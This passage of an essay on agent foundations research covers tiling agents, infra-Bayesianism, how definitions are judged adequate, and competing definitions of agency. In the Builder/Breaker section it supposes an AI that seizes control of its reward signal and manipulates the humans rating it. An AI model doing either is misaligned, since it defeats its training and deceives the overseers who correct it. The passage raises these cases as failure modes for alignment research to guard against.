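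Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". In that version of the theory, a single calculation chooses the whole policy, so no part of the agent has to trust another. An older version chooses each action separately, which suits the Vingean principle better, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red has the higher expected payoff, so it can end up with $5. To prove that this version tiles, they have to assume that such failures don't happen. They admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They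 then try narrower assumptions.

These theorems came twelve years after Armstrong's remark, although they are easy to prove. Few people were working on tiling for much of that time, so the delay is a poor measure of difficulty, but the length of the proofs can't have caused it. Researchers started out looking for a proof and are now looking for assumptions that an agent could reasonably make about itself.

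### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is better evidence against the bottleneck claim, because Kosoy still thinks its open theorems matter. In an interview with Will Petillo that was online by May 2024, she informally described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. The goal of her agenda is to turn this description into a formal definition and work out what follows from it.

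*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which predicts by Solomonoff's method and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy objects that no computer can run AIXI, that it comes with no guarantee about how well it does in any particular world, and that its goals concern only its own observations. She then writes down what a replacement should satisfy. For example, its starting probabilities should favour simple hypotheses, cover realistically complicated worlds, and allow an algorithm to find a nearly optimal plan for each hypothesis in a reasonable time. The agent should also have a regret bound.

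Regret is the reward an agent loses because it did not know its environment at the start. If the best possible policy earns v per round, regret after N rounds is vN minus what the agent earned. Suppose someone proves that an agent's regret is never more than 10√N. After a million rounds, it has lost at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The bound shows that the agent learns and limits how long this takes. One of Kosoy's objections to logical induction is that it lacks useful bounds on how fast it learns.

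Some natural requirements are impossible to meet. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 forever, the other gives 0 forever, and the agent can press only once. Whichever button it presses, it could be the wrong one, and the agent's regret would then grow by 1 every round, so no useful regret bound exists. We might rule out irreversible choices and then ask for a bound that grows modestly with the environment's complexity and the time it takes to get from one state to another. Kosoy shows that this is impossible too, using a terminal that gives a reward only for the right password. A random 40-bit password takes about 40 bits to describe and 40 steps to enter, but an agent that doesn't know the password needs about 550 billion tries on average. In both cases a short argument shows that the requirements have to change, much as Sawin and Demski's proof did for logical priors.

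Regret bounds normally assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. A real agent can't count on this, because the world is bigger than the agent and contains other agents that may be modelling it. Learning theorists call the problem non-realizability. Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, proposed infra-Bayesianism to deal with it. (Diffractor is the pen name of Alex Appel.)

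An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent knows that every second digit in a sequence is 0 but knows nothing about the others. Its hypothesis is then the set C of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0. The agent values each policy by its expected reward under the distribution in C that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest value: max_π min_{P ∈ C} E_P[reward | π]. It can therefore bet on the digits it can predict without having to settle on probabilities for the others.

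Isaac Levi and Peter Walley worked with sets of distributions decades earlier, under the name of imprecise probability. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains, the newer definition attaches an extra number, an offset, to each member of the set. A standard puzzle shows why the offset is useful. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. You win $1 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and can bet on red or black, again for $1. The cautious plan is to bet on black, because that plan wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, while a plan to bet on red might win with only 30.

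But suppose you learn that the ball isn't yellow and update each distribution in the usual way. There may be no black balls, so black's worst-case chance is now zero, while red's is one in three. You would abandon your plan and switch to red. The offset prevents this by recording what you would have expected to win from yellow under each distribution. If there are y yellow balls, black is worth (60 − y)/90 plus an offset of y/90, which is always 60/90. Red is worth 30/90 plus y/90, which may be as little as 30/90, so you stay with black. The resulting update rule is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical terms.

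Kosoy told Petillo that she arrived at infra-Bayesianism by thinking about logical uncertainty and that non-realizability became its motivation afterwards, so this definition didn't come from a list of requirements either. She had it by March 2021, when she discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021). Substantial regret bounds took longer. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves some for a simple setting in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed set of possible distributions. The agent doesn't know the set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it every round. Suppose one arm's expected reward can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6. A cautious agent who knew these ranges would choose the second arm and be sure of at least 0.5 on average, so regret is measured against 0.5 per round. The thesis gives an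 algorithm with an upper bound on this regret for certain families of hypotheses, and lower bounds for some special cases.

Announcing the thesis, Kosoy said it helped by "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach". She was using the theorems to test the definition, which fits her general view that you build a theory from plausible assumptions and gain confidence in it if it is rich, connects with other knowledge and explains things. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the regret analysis to a much wider class of decision problems.

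Theorems can also count against a definition. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension that treats the agent as part of the physical world, implies a "monotonicity principle": an agent can never prefer that a computation not be run, so it couldn't regard any experience as worse than no experience. David Matolcsi argued in 2023 that this was a serious problem, and in April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version without the principle.

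Some of the problems in Kosoy's 2023 list of open problems need proofs. Finding the best plan under uncertainty is known to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Kosoy asks whether it is even harder. She also asks how much computation an agent needs to learn in the bandit setting of her thesis, and whether the regret bounds extend to full reinforcement learning, where actions change the situation the agent faces next. Other problems on the list still need a definition. One is to find an infra-Bayesian version of the eluder dimension, a measure of how long a set of hypotheses can keep surprising a learner. The frugal starting probabilities described above don't exist yet either.

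Soares had argued that extra alignment researchers add little to an existing programme. Kosoy disagreed, writing that hers had many "shovel-ready problems that can be attacked in parallel", and she told Petillo that the main bottleneck was the number of people working on theory. Consistent with this, she announced a mentoring programme for new researchers in February 2025, though it fell through for lack of money. She released lectures on learning theory for alignment researchers that October, and was recruiting research fellows in January 2026. If she is right that many people could work on these problems at once, a good prover could do much of the work she wants new researchers for.

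### Finding work for mathematicians

By 2026, many mathematicians were looking for something to work on. In a discussion that year called *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician reported that colleagues feared for their jobs because amateurs were getting AI models to prove career-making theorems, and that some leading researchers were joining AI companies without having thought about extinction risk. The post was mainly an appeal to reach such researchers before the companies did, but a reader asked whether someone could set out the open problems of alignment in a form that mathematicians would understand, as MIRI had tried to do around 2012 to 2014.

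One commenter thought that many of the problems were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". The hard ones include proofs about programs, which have been part of the field since the work on tiling agents. Programs are so varied that we can prove little about them in general, and computability theorists make progress by working where there is more structure. The ill-defined ones include counterlogicals, statements about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so there is no correct answer to find, and logical induction does not settle the matter. The commenter argues that somebody first has to decide, on philosophical grounds, which properties a good answer should have, and then find a tractable formal version that is still relevant to AI. A working mathematician in the thread agreed.

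Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, is more pessimistic and doubts that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". In his experience, people are reluctant to spend years on a difficult question while keeping their basic concepts provisional. He mentions Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze as mathematicians who did work on foundations this way. He concedes that he may be deluded. His explanation is hard to test, because a newcomer who proposes a different problem might have missed the point or found a better problem.

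Mathematicians also have a professional reason to prefer precise problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions are worth "zero points" and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. People trained this way are likely to choose problems that are already precise, as tiling was. Others in the thread thought suitable work existed and recommended Kosoy's agenda and Resolution. One mathematician who was changing fields reported that Resolution's learning-theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. On that team, at least, the shortage of theorists that Kosoy described had become a shortage of people to hire and supervise them.

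Cheap provers affect the commenter's two categories differently. Collas (2026) writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that models now solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. No method can settle every question about programs, but a particular question may have a proof that people have failed to find, so "too hard" is no longer a good reason to leave it alone. Provers don't directly help with counterlogicals, because there is still no statement to give them.

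For the learning-theoretic agenda, the claim that definitions are the bottleneck does not hold in general. Precise questions stayed open for years, and their answers affected how much confidence the definitions deserved. Tiling is harder to classify, because p, the share of time spent on proofs, could have been large even though much of the work was on a condition that the field later relaxed. If proofs had been instant, researchers would mostly have learned the drawbacks of each workaround sooner. That might have led them to the probabilistic version years earlier, but they would still have had to decide that strict proof was the wrong requirement.

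## How a definition is judged right, and how much of the judging proof can do

The researchers on tiling decided that strict proof was the wrong requirement without a theorem to show it. They compared a precise condition with what they understood by trust and judged that the two didn't match. A candidate definition is adequate when it matches the concept it is meant for. The best-known account of how to assess adequacy comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

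### Carnap's four tests

Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, describes a preliminary step of using examples to fix which use of a word is at issue. For instance, Alfred Tarski's definition of truth covers true sentences but not true friends. Carnap then wanted the new concept to be exact, with clear rules for its use, and similar enough to the old one to serve in the cases that mattered. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state general laws or to connect the subject with established theories. Among candidates that do well on all three criteria, he preferred the simplest. The criteria are matters of degree and can conflict. "Fish" once included whales, and biologists gave up that similarity to the old concept because a concept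 without whales was more fruitful.

Carnap's main example was confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, and the hypothesis is that ticket 7 will lose. Its probability is 99.9%. You then learn that the winner is among the first ten tickets, and the probability falls to 90%. This evidence confirms the hypothesis if "confirmed" means "very probable given the evidence", but not if it means "more probable than before". Carl Hempel had shown that harmless-looking assumptions about confirmation lead to an absurd result, that every statement confirms every other. Carnap explained the absurdity by showing that some of the assumptions concern one meaning and some the other. He had mixed up the two himself in parts of his book's first edition. Hempel's derivation was valid, and it was useful because it revealed that the word covered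 two concepts.

Proofs help most directly in judging fruitfulness, because theorems are much of what makes a mathematical definition fruitful. They help in judging similarity only by showing what a definition implies, and someone who has the original concept must then say whether the implication is acceptable. Carnap's account also doesn't allow for a single correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we have to use a language other than the candidates' own to ask whether one candidate suits a purpose better than another.

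Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from imprecise wording and disappear when the wording improves. His reply is weaker in AI safety, because an operator who wants to be able to shut a machine down has a problem that doesn't come from wording. If a researcher proves that the machine has some exact property called corrigibility, the operator still needs a reason to think that the property will keep the off switch working.

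### Definitions that hold under pressure

John Wentworth's test is stricter than Carnap's because it concerns extreme cases. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he retells the story of a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded it for the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded it for total weight and got lumps of steel. Both measures were reasonable guides to output until the factory had a reason to exploit them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Wentworth expects a powerful AI to exploit a flawed definition of "good" far more thoroughly than any factory could. He calls a definition that withstands this kind of exploitation a "true name".

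He illustrates this with an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers want the leak to reveal nothing about the signals inside, which they interpret as zero correlation between the two. But zero correlation isn't enough. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the leaked signal Y is X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, which equals X³, so the correlation is zero. Yet an eavesdropper who receives Y can tell whether X is 0, because Y is 0 exactly when X is.

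Mutual information measures how much the leak reveals. Before listening, the eavesdropper faces three equally likely values, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. After listening, two equally likely values remain two-thirds of the time, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty, and one value remains the rest of the time, leaving no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so Y carries 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits of information about X.

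If the designers require zero mutual information instead, X and Y must be independent, meaning that learning Y doesn't change the probability of any value of X. Anything an eavesdropper calculates from Y is then independent of X too. This short proof covers every possible eavesdropper, including ones much cleverer than the designers, which testing could not do.

The proof assumes that Y includes everything the eavesdropper receives. A one-time pad encrypts a message by adding a random key to it, and each encrypted message on its own has zero mutual information with the original. But if the same key is used for two messages, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two originals. The pair therefore fails the test even though each encrypted message passes it alone. Mutual information is still the right measure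 here, but Y has to include both encrypted messages.

Wentworth's "acid test" for a true name is to prove, "both empirically and mathematically", that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties we expect of the concept. The proof starts from a list of those properties, which has to come from people's understanding of the concept.

Abram Demski thinks that the search for true names "sounds like magic" and is too restrictive. His counterexample is the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions that a human might take, rather than picking the best-looking one. If the human would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in ten thousand, because choosing from the top 1% multiplies any action's probability by at most 100. This guarantee holds for any meaning of "catastrophe". But it weakens as the fraction shrinks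 and the quantilizer optimises harder, so by Wentworth's standard the quantilizer is not a true name. Demski prefers to define how much optimisation is too much and then stay below that amount.

### Requirements that leave one candidate

A proof can sometimes show that only one definition meets a list of requirements. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a measure of how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities. He set three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. If all outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with the number of outcomes. If we split a choice into two stages, the total should be the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of the second.

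These requirements determine the formula. A choice among eight equal options is the same as three successive choices between two, so it must have three times the uncertainty of one such choice. The same reasoning applies to any power of any number, and the only increasing functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Grouping extends the result to unequal probabilities. For probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, we can divide six equal options into groups of three, two and one. The total uncertainty is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. Choosing within a group accounts for 1/2 × log₂ 3 + 1/3 × log₂ 2 = 1.126 bits on average, so choosing the group accounts for the other 1.459. The general formula is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which Shannon called entropy.

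Whether entropy is the right definition now depends on the requirements, which Shannon based on his understanding of communication. Suppose half of all users choose the same password, and the other half choose evenly among 2¹⁰⁰ others. The entropy is 51 bits, which would normally mean a very strong password, but an attacker who tries the most common password first gets into half the accounts. A security engineer may therefore prefer a measure that depends only on the most common password, which gives 1 bit here. This measure captures a different aspect of uncertainty and violates the requirement about two-stage choices, but no theorem shows that the engineer is wrong to drop that requirement.

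Shannon put little weight on the uniqueness theorem. He thought his definition was justified by its consequences, such as the theorem that entropy is the limit on how far any code can compress long messages. In Carnap's terms, he relied on fruitfulness.

### Squeezing a vague concept between two exact ones

Georg Kreisel found a way to argue that an exact definition covers precisely the same cases as an informal concept. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces this "squeezing argument" to a paper he published in 1967. Kreisel applied it to logical validity, the property of a statement that is true by logic alone:

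1. If the rules of a logic textbook prove a statement, it is valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth.
2. If a statement is valid, no mathematical structure makes it false, because such a structure would be a counterexample.
3. If no structure makes a statement of first-order logic false, the textbook rules prove it. This is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929.

The three steps form a circle, so a statement is provable exactly when it is valid, and valid exactly when no structure makes it false. Only step 3 is a mathematical theorem. We accept steps 1 and 2 because we already know something about validity, though much less than a definition of it.

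The method needs a concept with a sharp boundary. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives the example of a function that someone can compute by following step-by-step instructions. Teachers introduce the idea with a rough explanation and a few samples, but it still seems definite which functions qualify. No theorem could squeeze "tall", because it has no such boundary.

Alan Turing's analysis of computation has a similar structure. Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, who had asked for a method that decides, for any statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Someone who finds such a method can just present it, but proving that there isn't one requires defining what counts as a method, so the attempt to prove an impossibility created the need for the definition. Altair had written that Turing was trying to understand computation in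 order to build better computers, but when two commenters on *Agent foundations* corrected him, he conceded that he wasn't very confident about it.

Alonzo Church already had a candidate definition, and Stephen Kleene had proved it equivalent to another one, due to Gödel and Jacques Herbrand. Gödel remained unconvinced, with some reason, since two equivalent definitions can both leave out the same thing. Turing's 1936 paper changed his mind. Turing considered a human clerk who calculates on squared paper. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, has only finitely many states of mind, and at each step sees and changes only a few squares. Turing argued that a simple machine can imitate any such clerk. A clerk can also imitate any such machine by following its instructions, so clerks and machines compute the same functions.

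The mathematics in this argument is fairly easy. The hard part was describing the clerk in terms any reader would accept as true of calculation. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, argues that we can in this sense informally prove Church's thesis, the claim that the exact definition captures every computable function, though he admits that few philosophers agree. In a published dialogue between Alex and Elizabeth, who were planning to study how fields acquire a shared framework, Alex hopes agent foundations will succeed in the same way. He expects somebody to publish a framework in which all readers recognise what they had meant. He also says this reaction is fallible, because people can stop feeling confused even when their beliefs make no sense.

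A squeezing argument for "agent" would need two exact conditions, one that plainly makes a system an agent and one that every agent plainly meets. A prover could then try to show that any system meeting the second condition also meets the first. If that is false, the prover could return a counterexample, and a person would have to decide whether to call it an agent. Repeating this could narrow the gap between the conditions, but only if people's judgments are firm enough, and they are not firm about thermostats.

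### When the requirements leave nothing useful

Proofs can also show that a list of requirements asks for too much. *Optimisation measures*, a forum post from August 2023, looks for a number that expresses how much an action optimises, by analogy with Shannon's measure of information. The score depends on the probabilities of outcomes by default, their probabilities if the agent acts, and the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The post sets six formal requirements:

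1. The score changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
2. It stays the same if we multiply all utilities by a positive number.
3. It stays the same if we add a constant to all utilities.
4. It is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
6. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two plans, the score is the average of the plans' scores.

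A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it shouldn't merely repeat expected utility.

The main theorem shows that the first six requirements nearly force it to do so. Requirement 6 makes the score an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes. Requirement 5 makes these numbers rank all gambles as the utilities do, so by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, they can differ from the utilities only in their zero point and unit. Requirement 4 fixes the zero point, which leaves only the choice of unit, for example the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The post presents this as moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy all seven.

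Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up requirement 6. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would achieve a result at least as good, measured by a standard formula called KL divergence. If a good outcome has a 50% chance by default and an action raises it to 90%, the score is 0.74 bits. A coin toss between this action and doing nothing gives a 70% chance and a score of 0.13 bits, well below 0.37, the average of the two options' scores. The post shows that the measure is compatible with the other five requirements and calls it "not obviously weird". But if someone who wants a coin to show heads turns it heads up, the chance of heads rises from 50% to 100%, and Garrabrant's formula gives an infinite score. An older measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky gives 1 bit, which seems more sensible. Swapping the two distributions in Garrabrant's formula also gives 1 bit. A prover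 could calculate all of these numbers, but a person has to judge whether an infinite score is sensible.

Yudkowsky's measure has its own problems, because it counts how unlikely the default was to do at least this well and ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst with equal chance has an expected utility of only 2, but scores 0.79 bits. This violates requirement 5, which counts against the measure only if we accept the requirement, and a commenter on *Optimisation measures* doesn't. The commenter argues that robbing someone at gunpoint for less money than a menial job pays doesn't obviously take less optimisation. The theorem about six requirements led readers to ask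 what they wanted to measure, and one reply suggests that it may be how hard a result is to achieve or how useful it is, and that these lead to different requirements.

The requirements as written also have a flaw, which a prover would probably find first. Take an action that benefits the agent, and divide the agent's utilities by 2, then by 3, and so on. The score never changes, by requirement 2. But the utilities approach those of an agent that values every outcome equally. No action changes that agent's expected utility, so the score is zero by requirement 4. The original score must then also be zero by requirement 1, which contradicts requirement 5. The requirements are therefore inconsistent unless we exclude agents that are indifferent to everything. That fix is easy, and the main theorem still holds with it. But a prover asked only whether the six requirements are compatible could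 correctly answer "no" and stop, without addressing what the researchers wanted to know.

### Definitions taken from failed proofs

In the cases so far, people wrote down requirements or judgments first and proved something from them. But Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that mathematicians often find their definitions later, by studying proofs that fail.

Lakatos's main example is Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof that begins by removing one face and stretching the rest out flat. But a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof fails, rather than declare that the hollow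 cube is not a polyhedron, which would save the formula but teach us nothing. If we remove an outer face of the hollow cube, the inner surface remains in one piece and can't be stretched flat with the rest. The formula therefore holds for solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This condition, which nobody had listed as a requirement, becomes the definition of a useful class of solids.

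An example from the theory of functions comes with dates. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if a sequence of continuous functions settles down to a limit at every point, the limit is continuous too. Consider x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1. At x = 1 every function equals 1, but at every smaller x the values shrink towards 0, so the limit jumps. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that Cauchy's theorem had exceptions. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went through the proof and found the hidden assumption, which was that the sequence gets close to its limit everywhere at the same time. In the example, xⁿ falls below 0.01 by n = 44 if x is 0.9, but only by n = 459 if x is 0.99, and there is no value of n that works for every x below 1. Mathematicians now call the missing condition uniform convergence, and it is one of the basic concepts of analysis. (Karl Weierstrass had reached it by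 1841 but had not published it.)

These cases are the best evidence that proving can produce definitions. People supplied only a theorem they wanted to keep, and the definition came from the proof. If agent foundations works like this, the factor s by which instant proofs would speed up the rest of the research could be well above 1. But Abel's exceptions had been public for 21 years when Seidel published the concept. A prover that returns only a counterexample would leave researchers in the same position as Abel's readers, with a counterexample but no definition. It would help more if it also identified the step where a plausible proof fails and the extra assumption that would repair it.

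### Builder and Breaker

Demski describes a working version of this process in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a post from September 2022. He takes the method from a report by the Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. One researcher, the Builder, proposes a plan and argues that it is safe. The Breaker, who may be the same person, looks for a counterexample, which can be an implausible assumption or a case in which every assumption holds and the outcome is still bad. The Builder then repairs the argument or adds an assumption. Demski regards the game as cooperative, with the two roles guarding against different errors. A good counterexample should rule out as many similar plans as possible.

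Suppose Builder plans to train an AI by rewarding good behaviour. Breaker replies that the AI might learn to care about the reward signal and take control of it, since that goal fits the training data just as well. Breaker is pointing out that nothing in the plan rules this out, not predicting that it will happen. Builder can then have people rate imagined situations as well as real ones, so that they can mark tampering as bad before it happens. Breaker answers that the AI might manipulate the people giving the ratings.

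In Demski's account, the game has an informal early stage and a formal late stage. If the only objection to an argument is a fiddly technical one, that suggests the plan is plausible enough to be worth formalising. Players also notice that they keep needing the same undefined words, such as "agent", "optimisation" and "values", and Demski recommends working on their definitions. This gives the field a way to choose which concepts to define. He warns against solving a smaller problem in isolation, because the solution may not fit into any overall plan.

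A prover could play Breaker very well in the late stage, when the assumptions and the conclusion are precise. But much of the judging happens in the early stage, when there is no statement to refute. Breaker then has to think of an AI that satisfies the plan as Builder meant it, and recognise that the result would be bad.

The researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments that the method can mislead people, because if each speculative danger counts as a refutation, Builder soon retreats to contorted schemes and abandons simple ones that might have worked. Turner would rather find out under what conditions an AI comes to model its own training, and he thought experiments on existing systems could reduce much of the uncertainty. Demski agreed that Builder may answer a counterexample with an experiment. But he admitted to a bias against such evidence, because he doesn't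 see how to extend it with confidence from today's systems to far more capable ones. He compared such extrapolation to guessing what lies beyond a hill by examining only the near side.

### Whether experiments would judge better

The anonymous critic of Altair's essay goes further than Turner, arguing that a definition's elegance is weak evidence that it is adequate, because most formal ideas never turn out to describe anything. Without experiments, the critic adds, the field has no other way to tell whether a definition is adequate.

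A commenter called aysja replied that most experiments also fail, and that the successes of conceptual work have been valuable enough to justify its failures. The critic answered that a failed experiment at least rules something out. This is a good point, but proofs can rule things out too. Sawin and Demski's theorem ruled out Hutter's prior without any experiment. However, a proof can't rule out a definition that is consistent and achievable but irrelevant, which is the kind the critic is worried about.

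Altair concedes more in his replies than in the essay. By "experiments" he meant things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he had no theory ready to test, and he thought it might take a few more. So he and the critic agree that a theory must eventually be tested against real systems, and mostly disagree about how long a field can reasonably go without such a test.

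The answer depends on what kind of subject agency is. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, suggests that it might resemble the study of complex systems more than computation. Biologists found by measurement that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues knew from these measurements what to prove, and later derived the exponent from the geometry of networks such as blood vessels. If agency is like this, people could spend a long time formalising their intuitions without ever thinking of the right statement to prove.

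At least one prediction has come from theory. Cole Wyeth expected that a language model, without any extra training, would predict sequences drawn from Solomonoff's ideal distribution reasonably well, and he reports in the same thread that it does. He calls the connection very loose. The result is some evidence that these models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but it is little evidence about whether Solomonoff's definition of induction is adequate for a machine that is part of the world it predicts.

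*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a 2026 post, criticizes researchers for giving exact form to ideas that are still only metaphors. Its example is Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries between an agent and its surroundings, which begins with an employee who keeps work and private life apart and ends with a technical condition on probabilities. In Carnap's terms, the charge is that the definition is exact but nobody has checked its similarity to the original idea. A commenter asks why so few people have used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to see whether current models reason like logical inductors or infra-Bayesians. If the mathematics applies to any agent, it should apply to these models. Another commenter replies, much as Altair's essay does, that the systems that matter don't exist yet.

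In June 2026 a forum post called *Bunk in AF* rejected the compromise that the field just needs "more empirical grounding". It argued that the only sensible positions are that a purely conceptual theory of agency is possible and needs no experiments, or that there is no such field and the useful parts of the work belong to other subjects. Both sides can agree that much of the current work is bunk. Believers expect failed attempts in a young field, while sceptics take them as evidence that the field has no subject.

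This is a false choice, and *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, another post from that month, helps show why. The post, which was still under revision, distinguishes several levels at which we can define computation. The top level is what a Turing machine can compute, which doesn't depend on experiments. Lower down is the thesis that the problems we can solve in practice are those with polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n counts as polynomial, but even for n = 2 it needs about 10³⁰ steps. The thesis is useful because people have learned from experience that the polynomial algorithms they find for real problems mostly have small exponents. So a single subject can contain both definitions that need experiments and definitions that don't. A definition of "goal" that engineers can apply to a trained network is more like the polynomial-time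 thesis.

Experiments also need the right design to test a definition. In the radio example, however precisely a laboratory measured the correlation between X and Y, it would find zero. This would confirm that the device meets the designers' definition, but the definition would still be wrong. The designers could discover the error by hiring someone to try to read the secret. That test works because everybody agrees on what reading a secret means, but it covers only the eavesdroppers the designers can hire. The proof about zero mutual information covers all the others. For corrigibility, researchers can similarly have today's models try to get around a proposed definition, but the researchers have to decide for themselves which of the resulting behaviours count as resisting correction.

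## Agency and goals: the competing definitions

Published definitions of agency differ on whether a thermostat is an agent, and some also differ on whether a chess program is. Most go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system is an agent to the extent that treating it as one helps us predict it. In what he called the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, then expect it to do whatever best serves those wants. In the physical stance, we instead predict from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

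*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws are more convenient for describing a falling stone, because if we said that it wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. Assuming a goal works better for a chess computer. Nobody can foresee its next move by tracing currents through its circuits, but a chess player who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, heat it" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" and predicts the same behaviour.

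The usefulness of the intentional stance also depends on who is predicting. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. Control theorists model it as a network of feedback loops and attribute minimal agency to it. Cognitive scientists would probably not call it an agent, because it has no memory system and no inner representation of a goal, while developmental biologists see a clear case of goal-directed behaviour. Hallgren argues that each group's model predicts well in some conditions, so calling something an agent is a choice of model. Dennett's account can't be used in proofs until someone specifies how to measure usefulness. Researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators have tried to make his idea exact in three papers.

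### Comparing two explanations

Orseau and colleagues imagine an observer who starts with even odds on two hypotheses. If the system is a device, a fixed rule connects what it senses to what it does. If it is an agent, it pursues some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Let D be the probability that the device rules give to the actions the observer has seen, averaged over all the rules with more weight on the more plausible ones. Let A be the same average over goals. By Bayes' rule,

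P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

They tested this on an object moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the object's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The possible goals were the balloons. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

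These verdicts depend heavily on the hypotheses the observer considers. In one test, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like an agent to an observer who allowed for changes of goal, and like a device to one who didn't. An object that followed the walls also looked like a device, but "stay near the walls" was not one of the four goals the observer considered.

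We could try to avoid such choices by including every rule that a computer can follow and giving simpler rules more weight, as Solomonoff did. But a device rule could then contain a general program for pursuing goals. If that program takes c bits, we can turn any description of an agent into a device description only c bits longer. The odds in favour of agency could never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty for slow programs, but they note that almost everything may then look like an agent, and they propose reducing the weight of goals to compensate. They already needed a view about which things are agents to choose that correction. The disagreement is therefore about whether the definition is adequate, since nobody disputes Bayes' rule.

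### What the system would do if its actions had other effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the optimal size for blocking a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently.

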